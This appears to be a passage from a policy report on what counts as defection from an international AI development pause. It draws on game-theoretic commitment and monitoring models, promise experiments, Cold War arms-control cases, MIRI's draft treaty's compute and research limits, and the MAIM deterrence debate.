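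Han and colleagues then let developers commit to Safe play before the race. A commitment takes effect only if both accept it. This gives five strategies, which differ from the five in the table above:

- Stay out and play Unsafe.
- Stay out and play Safe.
- Commit, then play Unsafe anyway.
- Commit and play Safe with a partner who also commits, but play Unsafe otherwise.
- Do the same, and also punish a partner who breaks the commitment.

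Punishment slows the violator by up to one step a round, which can cut its speed from 1.5 to 0.5, below that of a Safe developer. The punisher also slows down, by 0.3 steps in one setting and by a full step in another. In another version, an outside institution punishes violators without slowing the other developer. Nobody punishes a developer that never committed. The model therefore treats the same Unsafe act differently depending on whether the developer had promised to avoid it, as the second view does.

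When the risk of disaster is low, developers that don't commit and play Unsafe dominate the population. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, developers that commit and punish violators dominate. At higher risks, developers that play Safe without committing dominate. If punishment takes a lot of resources, some developers that break their commitment can persist.

Han and colleagues compare this with a system that punishes every Unsafe developer, whether or not it made a promise. If punishment is effective and takes few resources, that system also suppresses risk-taking in the low-risk range, where the developers would have gained from it. Voluntary commitments avoid this problem and, when punishment takes many resources, also reduce Unsafe play in the middle range. This is partly because committed developers play Unsafe against anyone who refuses to commit, so a developer that stays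 out escapes punishment but can't take advantage of their restraint.

These results depend heavily on who suffers from a disaster. In the model, only the developer that took the risk loses its gains, so even a 30% chance of disaster can be acceptable for the pair. Letting non-members take that chance would be much harder to defend if an accident could kill people outside the race. The model supports voluntary commitments where developers bear most of the risk themselves, but a different danger motivates proposals for a pause.

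It also assumes that someone punishes violators. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a different model of competing labs, in which a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold. Together, the two models suggest that a promise without a penalty does little to restrain a company pursuing a large prize.

Punishing those who break an agreement does nothing to make others join it. In *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, Han (2021) studies this problem in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, without an AI race. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Before playing, each player decides whether to join an agreement to cooperate, and if both join, they share the cost of running it. A strategy specifies whether a player joins, whether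 it cooperates under an agreement, and whether it cooperates without one, so there are eight strategies.

An institution has a fixed budget per player for rewarding those who comply or punishing those who cheat. A player gains 1 by breaking the agreement, so either method must change payoffs by more than 1 to make compliance worthwhile. If two players join and comply, each gets 1 minus half the shared cost, compared with 0 each if both stay out and defect. Fines do not change that comparison, so under fines joining is worthwhile only if the shared cost is below 2. A reward of 2 for each compliant player raises that limit to 6.

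Han finds that rewards usually produce more cooperation than punishments if the budget is large enough. Spending part of the budget on rewarding anyone who joins the agreement can increase cooperation further, especially when the rest is spent on punishment. If that part is too large, however, too little money remains for enforcement, and players join for the reward and then defect. Han assumes that rewards and punishments are equally cost-effective, but notes that rewards may become expensive when most players comply.

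This suggests offering members of an AI agreement something valuable, such as access to chips, for as long as they comply. Neither model covers leaving an agreement openly, because players in the first keep one strategy throughout the race and players in the second meet only once.

### Whether a promise changes conduct

The commitment models leave out the possibility that people may keep a rule because they dislike breaking a promise, even when nobody can punish them. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested this in a laboratory with real money. In their main version, player A could choose Out, which gave each player $5, or In, which left the outcome to player B. B could then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. If B rolled, B got $10 and A got $12, unless the die came up one, in which case A got nothing.

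If A went home with nothing, A could not tell whether B had taken the money or rolled a one, so B could cheat without A being certain of it. In some sessions, B could first send A an anonymous written message. Charness and Dufwenberg sorted the results by whether B had sent a promise, empty talk or no message.

Without messages, 20 of the 45 B players (44%) chose to roll. When B players could send a message, 28 of 42 (67%) did, and the other 14 took the money. The share of A players who chose In rose from 56% to 74%. The messages were not binding, but they made both trust and trustworthy behaviour more common.

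Charness and Dufwenberg explain the change by guilt. A promise raises the other person's expectations, and people want to avoid letting that person down. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, disputes this. He switched some partners after they had exchanged messages, so a player could face someone who had received a promise from another player. Expectations alone did not account for the effect, and he concludes that people prefer to keep promises for their own sake. His conclusion is closer to the second view, which holds that it matters who made the promise.

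*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that repeating the experiment under double-blind conditions gave results statistically indistinguishable from the original. This makes it less likely that the players behaved well out of concern for their reputation with the experimenters.

This evidence shows that an unenforced promise can change what individuals do when the stakes are a few dollars. It is weak evidence about governments, whose leaders face much stronger temptations and may inherit promises from their predecessors. A promise might still affect the officials and researchers who would have to carry out a violation, but the experiments did not test that.

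### Joining, preparing and leaving

The hardest case for the second view is a country that joins a pause, obeys every rule and spends the time preparing to leave. It builds power stations and data centres, buys chips and trains engineers. It then gives the required notice, waits for it to expire and begins a training run much larger than any it could have attempted before the pause.

If the agreement allowed the preparations, the country passes the test, because it did nothing the agreement prohibited before it left and had no obligation under it afterwards. The International Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. It held that Czechoslovakia could lawfully build the works to divert the river but acted unlawfully when it began operating them.

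In Gan's model of such preparation, a follower starts six months behind a leader, and both keep adding computing power during the pause. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. After a year of full compliance it would need 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a country can become better placed to break out without breaking any rule.

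Gan calculates these times for a secret advance against a leader that stays paused. Open withdrawal is less dangerous because the leader knows it is coming. If the follower gives a year's notice at month 12, the leader has until month 24 to prepare its own restart. In a treaty with many parties, one member's departure does not release the others, so the leader would also have to give notice promptly to make use of the warning.

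A defender of the second view can say that this is a flaw in the agreement, and that negotiators who fear preparation should restrict it or attach conditions to leaving. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) attach conditions to leaving in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft lets a country withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year, the country must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable.

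Under these terms, a country that gives notice of withdrawal but keeps its clusters defects, because it breaks an obligation while still a party to the agreement. Scher and colleagues say that these conditions go beyond those they readily found in earlier treaties. They also mention stricter options, such as a switch that would let China and the United States each permanently disable the other's clusters. A country that had prepared to leave could then lose most of what it had built.

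The draft goes further than the second view can justify, because it allows members to use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against any country trying to develop superintelligence, including one that has left or never joined. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision, and sets a presumption against selling AI chips to non-members.

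A country that never joined has broken no promise under either draft, so its conduct cannot be defection on this view. Members could lawfully refuse to sell it chips, but they would need another legal basis to attack it. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, which recognises it "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers dispute how far that right extends to attacks that have not yet happened. The argument for force rests on the danger of superintelligence, so its strength does not depend on whether the country knew of the treaty.

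Tough exit terms may also discourage countries from joining. In Han's model, a higher cost of participation keeps more players out of the agreement, where they cannot be punished for cheating. The MIRI drafts try to counter this by also putting pressure on countries that stay out. Such pressure can fail. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a nuclear weapon, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting sanctions did not stop its programme.

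## Third view: defection is an advance large enough to shift power before rivals can respond

On the third view, "defection" should mean a breakout, which is a rapid or secret advance that secures a strategic gain before rivals can respond, even if no rule forbade it. A country about to build superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it has signed a treaty, while exceeding a training cap by 1% hardly threatens anyone.

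On this view, a secret training run counts as defection only if the resulting model would give the country an advantage that its rivals could not match or undo in time. The same test applies to a research grant or a new cluster. Rivals have to apply the test before they know the outcome. If they catch an advance early and respond, power never shifts, so the definition has to cover advances that would have shifted power if rivals had not responded.

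Taken literally, the definition is too broad. Most countries cannot respond to anything the United States or China does in AI, so every new American model would be defection against them. A narrower version counts an advance as defection only against rivals that could have responded with more time. These rivals have a response window, the time in which they can respond to a breakout before its effect becomes lasting, and a breakout succeeds if they cannot respond within it.

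### Military significance

American officials used a similar standard in the Cold War. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, and senators wanted to know how much cheating the United States had to be able to catch. The negotiator Paul Nitze told them that verification was effective if it revealed any "militarily significant" violation early enough for the United States to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has applied much the same test to its arms treaties in the past.

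The START assessment's distinction between detecting a violation, judging its importance and responding in time is also useful for AI. Suppose inspectors find 500 undeclared chips. At the speed assumed earlier in this report, these would take about five and a half years to complete a training run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 20,000 chips, the same run would take 50 days. Failing to declare either stockpile would break a duty to declare chips, but a rival that needs three months to respond would be too late only in the second case.

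In the debate over START, intelligence agencies estimated how uncertain their monitoring would be, and the military's Joint Staff assessed how much that uncertainty mattered. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the Joint Staff repeatedly concluded that the risk had low military significance. The United States could therefore accept a treaty it could not monitor perfectly.

The INF Treaty shows that the number of violations can be a poor guide to their importance. An official American report in 1993 listed six Soviet violations. In one, Soviet crews moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times when the treaty didn't allow it, although Soviet officials had reported the movements themselves. In another, Soviet officials refused for ten days to let Americans X-ray missiles leaving a factory. Under the same treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles that could carry 3,154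 warheads. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, judges none of the six violations militarily significant and attributes them mostly to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure.

It is easier to list treaty violations than to judge their military significance, even after the rival has collapsed. The Senate had asked the president to compare the military significance of Soviet violations with that of Soviet compliance. Hafemeister, a physicist who worked on arms treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, complains that the 1993 report dealt with this comparison for the INF Treaty in one sentence.

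### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, but this one was far inland. The rule was meant to prevent a breakout. Large radars take years to build, so a country that already had them in the right places could set up a nationwide missile defence much faster than one starting from nothing.

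Soviet officials claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that it violated the treaty. The Soviet Union had therefore defected on the second view, but it is less clear that it had on the third. Hafemeister calls the radar a clear-cut violation but not a militarily significant one, because it would have done little to help shoot down American missiles.

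The US government still took it seriously. American negotiating instructions held by the Reagan Library describe dismantling the radar as the only appropriate resolution, and the administration would not conclude a new strategic arms agreement while the radar stood. *The Verification Issue*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, lists missile-tracking radar among the most serious of the militarily significant Soviet violations. It also rejects the assumption that any advantage the Soviet Union gained in secret would be too small to matter.

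These judgements may conflict partly because they address different questions. One radar could not defend the Soviet Union from a missile attack, but it could have shortened the time needed to build a system that might do so. Negotiators of an AI pause would face the same difficulty with a large data centre that sits idle today but could make a later breakout much faster.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

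Gan calculates how much monitoring a pause needs, given the time that each country has to respond. His model takes the payoff table used throughout this report and adds a choice about whether to join, a cost of monitoring and a chance to respond. One country leads in AI and the other follows, and the game proceeds in four steps:

1. The leader proposes a monitoring rate, m. This is the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce if one country were secretly advancing.
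2. The follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race and get 1.0 each.
3. If it accepts, each country pays 27 × m for monitoring. Both then choose, at the same time, whether to pause or secretly advance.
4. If only one country advances and a finding arrives within the response window, w, the other can restart its own programme, which leaves both with 1.0. If no finding arrives in time, the violator gets 3.2 and the other country gets 0.6.

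The threat to restart is credible because a country that discovers a breakout in time gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by continuing to wait. Monitoring costs don't affect this choice, since the country has already paid them.

The next step is to find the monitoring rate that makes a breakout unattractive. Findings arrive at random at a constant average rate, so the probability that none arrives within the window is e^(−mw). A country therefore has no incentive to break out if

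3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

The left side is the expected payoff of a secret advance, and the right side is the payoff of a joint pause. Rearranging gives the deterrence condition, m ≥ ξ/w, where

ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

Here T is the payoff of an unanswered breakout (3.2), C is the payoff of a joint pause (2.5) and R is the payoff of a race (1.0). Gan calls ξ the breakout temptation. With these payoffs, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383.

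The follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, so the leader has 12 months to detect a breakout. Deterring the follower then takes 0.383/12, or about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, the leader has only a 32% chance of detecting a breakout in time, and the average wait for a finding is 31 months. A 32% chance is enough because the follower gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, which makes its expected gain and expected loss equal.

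Both countries must also prefer a monitored pause to a race. Before monitoring is counted, a joint pause gives each country 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than that. This participation condition limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At the start of the pause, the required monitoring lowers each country's payoff by about 0.86, to 1.64, which is still well above the 1.0 from racing. A voluntary pause is possible as long as the monitoring rate needed for deterrence is no higher than the rate both countries will accept.

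Monitoring that deters a breakout may not stop one. If a government breaks out anyway, through recklessness or miscalculation, it has a 68% chance of success at the minimum monitoring rate. Reducing that chance to 10% would require about 0.19 findings a month under Gan's formula and cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. Even the most monitoring that both countries would pay for gives only a 49% chance of catching a breakout in time. In this model, then, a voluntary agreement depends much more on removing the incentive to break out than on stopping a breakout once it has begun.

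### Why time runs out

The 12-month window shrinks even if both countries comply fully, because the follower could catch up faster as its computing power grows. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed a month | Payoff after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
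| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A shorter window requires more monitoring. The deterrence and participation conditions meet at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months long and the monitoring needed to deter a breakout is the most that each country would agree to pay for. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but neither country would agree to pay for enough of it. By month 24, each country would get a higher payoff from racing (1.0) than from paying for the monitoring needed.

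The same conduct can therefore be harmless early in a pause and decisive later. Monitors who need ten months to discover a secret programme will be in time if it began on the first day of the pause, but if it began a year later, the follower will have caught up before they discover it.

The last workable date is sensitive to the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost makes the pause impossible from the start. If a country needs two months to restart after a finding, the date is month 10.9. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much research computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for a pause to begin at the original monitoring cost. An agreement that also commits both countries to the same safety research could last longer, until month 25.5, because the pause is then worth more to both.

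More dangerous races can also make deterrence harder. The payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries advance, but Gan's separate simulation of AI development puts it at 80% for a race that begins at the start of the pause. At that level, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so in this version a pause becomes workable only after 6.1 months. It stops being workable at month 10.4.

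The third view's most important assumption is that a follower gains a decisive advantage as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader. But if the leader restarts on schedule, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. Someone who thinks only this final milestone matters would not count the follower's lead as a breakout. People can use the model to measure how long an advance takes, but they still have to decide which advance would shift power.

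Gan's paper is a preprint, and its national payoffs, monitoring costs and catch-up times are assumed or fitted to a scenario, not measured. He describes the dates as conditional on these inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last. The model has no false alarms, and it counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Real inspections may also expose military secrets, which could make governments refuse monitoring they can easily afford. The more robust result is that if a pause lets computing power grow, it needs faster detection or cheaper monitoring as it goes on.

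### A bid for dominance without a treaty

Gan's breakout takes place within an agreement, but the third view also covers countries that have agreed to nothing. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, predict that in that case rivals will sabotage any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", and that the expectation of sabotage will discourage such bids. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks first because the other could still destroy it in response.

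Like Katzke and Futerman, Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals have reason to attack a project close to superintelligence, since it endangers them whether or not its makers keep control. They also think rivals have the means. Spies could learn about the project, and insiders or hackers could secretly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, a rival could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, if that failed too, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no state can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground could take three to five times as long.

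They conclude that states will break a moratorium treaty unless force backs it up. Armed forces want some of the capabilities it would forbid, and without verification each side would continue developing them in secret for fear that the other was doing so. A holder of the second view can reply that this is a reason to enforce agreements and doesn't show that breaking one is unimportant.

MAIM is meant to apply to only some AI development, most clearly an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this could compress ten years of progress into one. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the earlier pace. A rival that could tolerate a six-month gap today might therefore have good reason to fear the same gap once research is automated.

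On the third view, sabotage that puts the saboteur decisively ahead should also count as defection, since it shifts power just as a breakout does. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney notes that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. He thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on itself.

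### No clear line

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no trigger for a response as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A leader can enlarge its training runs and data centres gradually, without ever taking a step that seems to justify an attack. They call this the "salami slicing" problem.

A reply posted under their article, apparently by one of MAIM's proposers, proposes fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems as one red line. It argues that such a project would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. Governments could add other red lines through official and unofficial talks.

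Delaney is not sure this line is clear enough, because companies can automate research gradually. But he gives two reasons why deterrence might work without a clear line. NATO has never specified exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a member shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew incursions were safe. A rival could also start with minor sabotage, which would show the leader where the limit is and leave time to negotiate.

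These replies defend deterrence well, since deterrence only requires the leader to fear a response, but they are less helpful for defining defection. If a government accuses its rival of seeking dominance, other countries need a way to tell whether the accusation is true, and they can't do that with a deliberately vague threshold.

A rival may also mistake routine work for a breakout. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a scenario in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage what it takes to be a race to superintelligence, but China is planning a national cloud computing service. Or a rival may miss a real breakout, because better algorithms can produce a large advance without a visible increase in chips. The article cites the surprise in Washington when the Chinese company DeepSeek released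 its R1 model in January 2025.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They argue that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would let them avoid relying on spying alone and avoid attacking data centres that only serve customers. They also suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a project and report whether it complies without revealing its secrets. AI Frontiers responds that these tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late, and that rapid progress could leave so little time that a frightened government attacks before it is sure. Such a mistake would be worse than wrongly suspending a treaty, because the victim might have broken no rule.

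Even a government that is sure may not act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most people now see training an AI model as legitimate and bombing a data centre as an outrage. They also note that in 2018 the United States left open the option of using nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government might decide that the risk of nuclear war was worse than the risk of American dominance.

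Delaney breaks the MAIM prediction into three steps and estimates a probability for each. He gives a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China's sabotage would delay American AI development by at least six months and, if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are personal judgements, but they show how MAIM can be unlikely overall even when each step is plausible.

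That would be a serious problem for MAIM as a forecast, but a less serious one for the third view, because an advance can shift power whether or not anyone is willing to stop it.

### Whether tolerating small breaches invites larger ones

If governments respond only to breakouts, a rival can advance through a series of breaches that are each too small to matter on their own. In Gan's example, a pause needs a response window of at least 6.89 months. Six breaches that each shortened a 12-month window by 0.9 months would reduce it to 6.6 months, which is too short, although none came close to a breakout. Governments therefore have to assess the military significance of the running total as well as of each violation.

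When the Senate considered START in 1992, Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's standard and added that verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. Monitors would therefore look for small breaches, but the government would not have to treat each one as an emergency.

It is harder to establish whether tolerance encourages cheating. The Heritage Foundation argues that Soviet violations were not deterred and that dismissing small, secret gains was a mistake. Under the INF Treaty, however, the Soviet Union changed its practice after the United States raised the forbidden missile movements in the treaty's joint commission. This shows that a mild response can work, but it provides little evidence about what happens when violations are ignored. The Soviet Union was also in decline, and a rival growing stronger might have been less accommodating.

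The United States did not treat all serious disputes alike, either. In 1990 it learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, a type the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate. The three countries, none of which was a party to the treaty, had 72 of them. American officials concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty. The administration still told the Senate that it was not worth delaying the benefits of START until the missiles were gone. An earlier administration, by contrast, had made removal of the Krasnoyarsk radar a condition for any such agreement.

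An AI agreement could make this choice less arbitrary by setting out different responses in advance. An undeclared cluster too small to affect the response window might lead to an inspection and a deadline for correcting the records. A larger cluster, or repeated small ones, might allow the other side to suspend part of the agreement, and only evidence of a breakout would justify restarting frontier development. Since the response window shrinks as computing power grows, the cluster size that triggers each response would have to fall over time.

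## Where caps and research bans separate forbidden work from ordinary development

Governments must agree on what counts as a breach before they can match their response to its size. In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues at MIRI try to define breaches with tests that an inspector can apply, such as the number of chips in a building or operations in a training run. They prefer numerical limits because vaguer ones lead to arguments over interpretation, and they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

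### The four limits

The draft sets three limits on training and one on hardware:

- **10²² FLOP:** a training run above this size needs approval and monitoring.
- **10²³ FLOP:** the draft bans post-training above this size. Post-training is further training of a model after its initial training, and it includes any training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- **10²⁴ FLOP:** the draft bans all training above this size.
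- **16 H100-equivalents:** a cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility, where other members can monitor it. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia that can perform about 990 trillion operations a second.

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them or work together on a task. Countries would have 120 days to move their clusters into declared facilities and register them with a new technical body, which would run the agreement day to day. After that, a country could still own large clusters, but hiding one would be a breach. A company could buy a larger cluster without breaking the rules if it put the chips in a declared facility and the technical body approved the transfer.

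The draft also lets the United States and China, which would jointly govern the agreement, limit how many AI chips members produce each year. The limit is meant to stop a country from building up enough capacity for a quick breakout after it withdraws. Under such a limit, some of the preparations for withdrawal that were lawful in the earlier example would be a breach.

Because the limit on post-training is lower than the limit on training new models, a company could, with approval, train a new model with 2 × 10²³ FLOP but could not spend the same amount on improving a model that predates the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 there were already between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download some of these models, so an agreement could not stop people from using them, but it could try to stop developers from making them much stronger.

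### What sixteen chips can do

The largest cluster that a country could leave undeclared has 16 H100s. At full speed, each chip performs 990 trillion operations a second, so the cluster performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, it would take about 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

Chips in real training runs spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 40% of full speed, a plausible rate for a large run, the cluster would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. The 10,000 chips in this report's first training-run example would reach 10²² in 17 minutes and 10²⁴ in 28 hours.

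The limit on clusters therefore supports the ban on large training runs, because anyone using a small undeclared cluster would need years to break the ban. It gives less support to the limit on post-training. Sixteen chips reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days at full speed, or in six months at 40% of that speed, so a developer could break that limit without owning a cluster large enough to declare.

Scher and colleagues also arrive at 7.3 days and two years, but they assume that the chips run at half speed and use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A developer could lower the official size of a run through its choice of number format. Scher and colleagues' draft prevents this by counting either the operations performed or the equivalent 16-bit work, whichever is higher. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023),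 also bans AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP but defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Parties could therefore dispute how to count the less precise operations common in AI training.

### When approval decides

Under MIRI's draft, a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP is a breach unless American and Chinese inspectors at the facility have both approved it in writing. Before they do, the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. The code may use only techniques on an approved list.

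The draft treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a looser approval procedure than MIRI's later draft. Under Article IV of the book's treaty, a developer automatically has approval if the international agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend this deadline. A laboratory that reports a planned run, hears nothing and starts on day 31 would comply with the book's treaty but breach the later draft.

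Both versions allow exemptions for work such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but the developer must get permission first.

### Why the drafts presume a purpose

Both drafts ban the pursuit of superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. Intent is just as hard to establish, because a developer can claim that a very large model is only for translation, and may sincerely believe it.

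Article II of the draft treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids this problem by presuming intent: unauthorised AI development that exceeds the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". MIRI's later draft keeps the clause. An accuser then has to show only that a run exceeded a limit and was unauthorised, and the accused country cannot excuse the run afterwards by giving a harmless reason. Some countries' drug laws similarly presume that a person caught with more than a certain quantity meant to sell it.

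This makes a breach much easier to establish, but it also treats very different breaches alike. Under the draft, an unauthorised run of 1.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP for weather forecasting is presumed to have the same aim as a run a hundred times larger. That matters because the draft allows responses up to military force against attempts at superintelligence.

Other parts of the draft reduce the risk of an excessive response. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a country has five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation, and the governing council can respond to a confirmed violation with extra monitoring. If members use force, the council reviews whether it was proportionate. The presumption settles the question of the violator's intent, but members still have to judge how dangerous the violation was.

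The presumption also applies only to the limits on training, so a country accused of forbidden research can still argue that its work would not have brought superintelligence closer.

### Permitted, controlled and banned research

Because developers can get round a cap on computation with better methods, MIRI's draft also restricts research. It covers four kinds:

- training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computation needed to develop it;
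- methods for training AI outside monitored facilities or evading the limits on computation;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research in these four categories is either controlled or prohibited. Controlled research can go ahead if the member country monitors it and lets the technical body review it. Members must prevent prohibited research and may not fund, teach or publish it. Other research is permitted, including work on specific applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

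A division of the technical body, with a representative from each member, would interpret these categories and answer researchers' questions. It could also change the categories, though the United States and China would each have a veto. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could move the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A project could therefore become forbidden while it was under way. On the second view, only work done after the change would be defection.

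The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* restricts a wider range of ordinary research than the later draft, but its boundary is clearer. Its Article VIII restricts any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models that would make them more capable, or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning. A training method that cuts costs by 5% clearly falls under Article VIII. The later draft would probably permit that method, but whether the draft would permit one that cuts costs by 40% depends on what counts as a "dramatic" reduction.

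Safety research is harder to classify, because some of it also makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew partly out of research on making AI do what people want, and it also helped turn language models into useful commercial products. The training rules allow exemptions for safety evaluations, but the article on research has no separate exemption for safety work. Researchers who found a safer training method that also produced a much more capable model would need a ruling on whether they could continue. The success of a pause would depend heavily on such rulings, since a pause is meant to give safety research time to catch up.

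Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using existing models, though any large cluster that ran them would be monitored. Miotti's treaty differs sharply, banning the possession and use of systems above the cap as well as their development. MIRI's draft is less clear about research into getting better results from a finished model, for example by giving it more time to work on each question. Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that the restrictions should cover advances in the algorithms used to run models, but the relevant item in their list mentions only training methods. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute substantially to building superintelligence. The case for leaving existing models alone weakens as the models available when an agreement begins become better at AI research.

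Applied to some specific cases, MIRI's draft gives these results:

| Activity | Status |
|---|---|
| Running a model that predates the agreement | Permitted, with monitoring on large clusters |
| Training a new model with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | Permitted without approval |
| Training a new model with 2 × 10²³ FLOP | Needs American and Chinese approval |
| Training an old model further with 2 × 10²³ FLOP | Banned unless exempt |
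| Training a new model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned unless exempt |
| Keeping 20 connected H100s in an undeclared building after the 120 days | Banned |
| Developing AI for medical diagnosis without advancing general capabilities | Permitted within the training limits |
| Inventing a way to train general-purpose AI with a tenth of the computation | Controlled or prohibited |

Restrictions on publishing research have a precedent in American nuclear law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless the government released it. MIRI's draft instead permits research unless it falls within a restricted category. American courts might still not accept the restrictions. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the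 Supreme Court could decide whether such a ban violated freedom of speech. MIRI published a separate paper in September 2025 on the constitutional challenges that limits on AI research could face in the United States.

### Chemicals and nuclear power

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also separates weapons from useful civilian work, mainly by purpose. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds a type and quantity consistent with that purpose.

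Chlorine shows why the drafters chose this test. Waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water, so banning it would be absurd. But international investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in 2018. Syria had joined the convention in 2013, so using chlorine as a weapon would be a breach, although owning it was not.

The convention treats an unexplained quantity of a chemical as evidence of a forbidden purpose. It also limits each country to one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, even for permitted purposes. MIRI's draft instead makes quantity the main test, treating development that uses more than a set amount of computation as forbidden unless the developer has permission.

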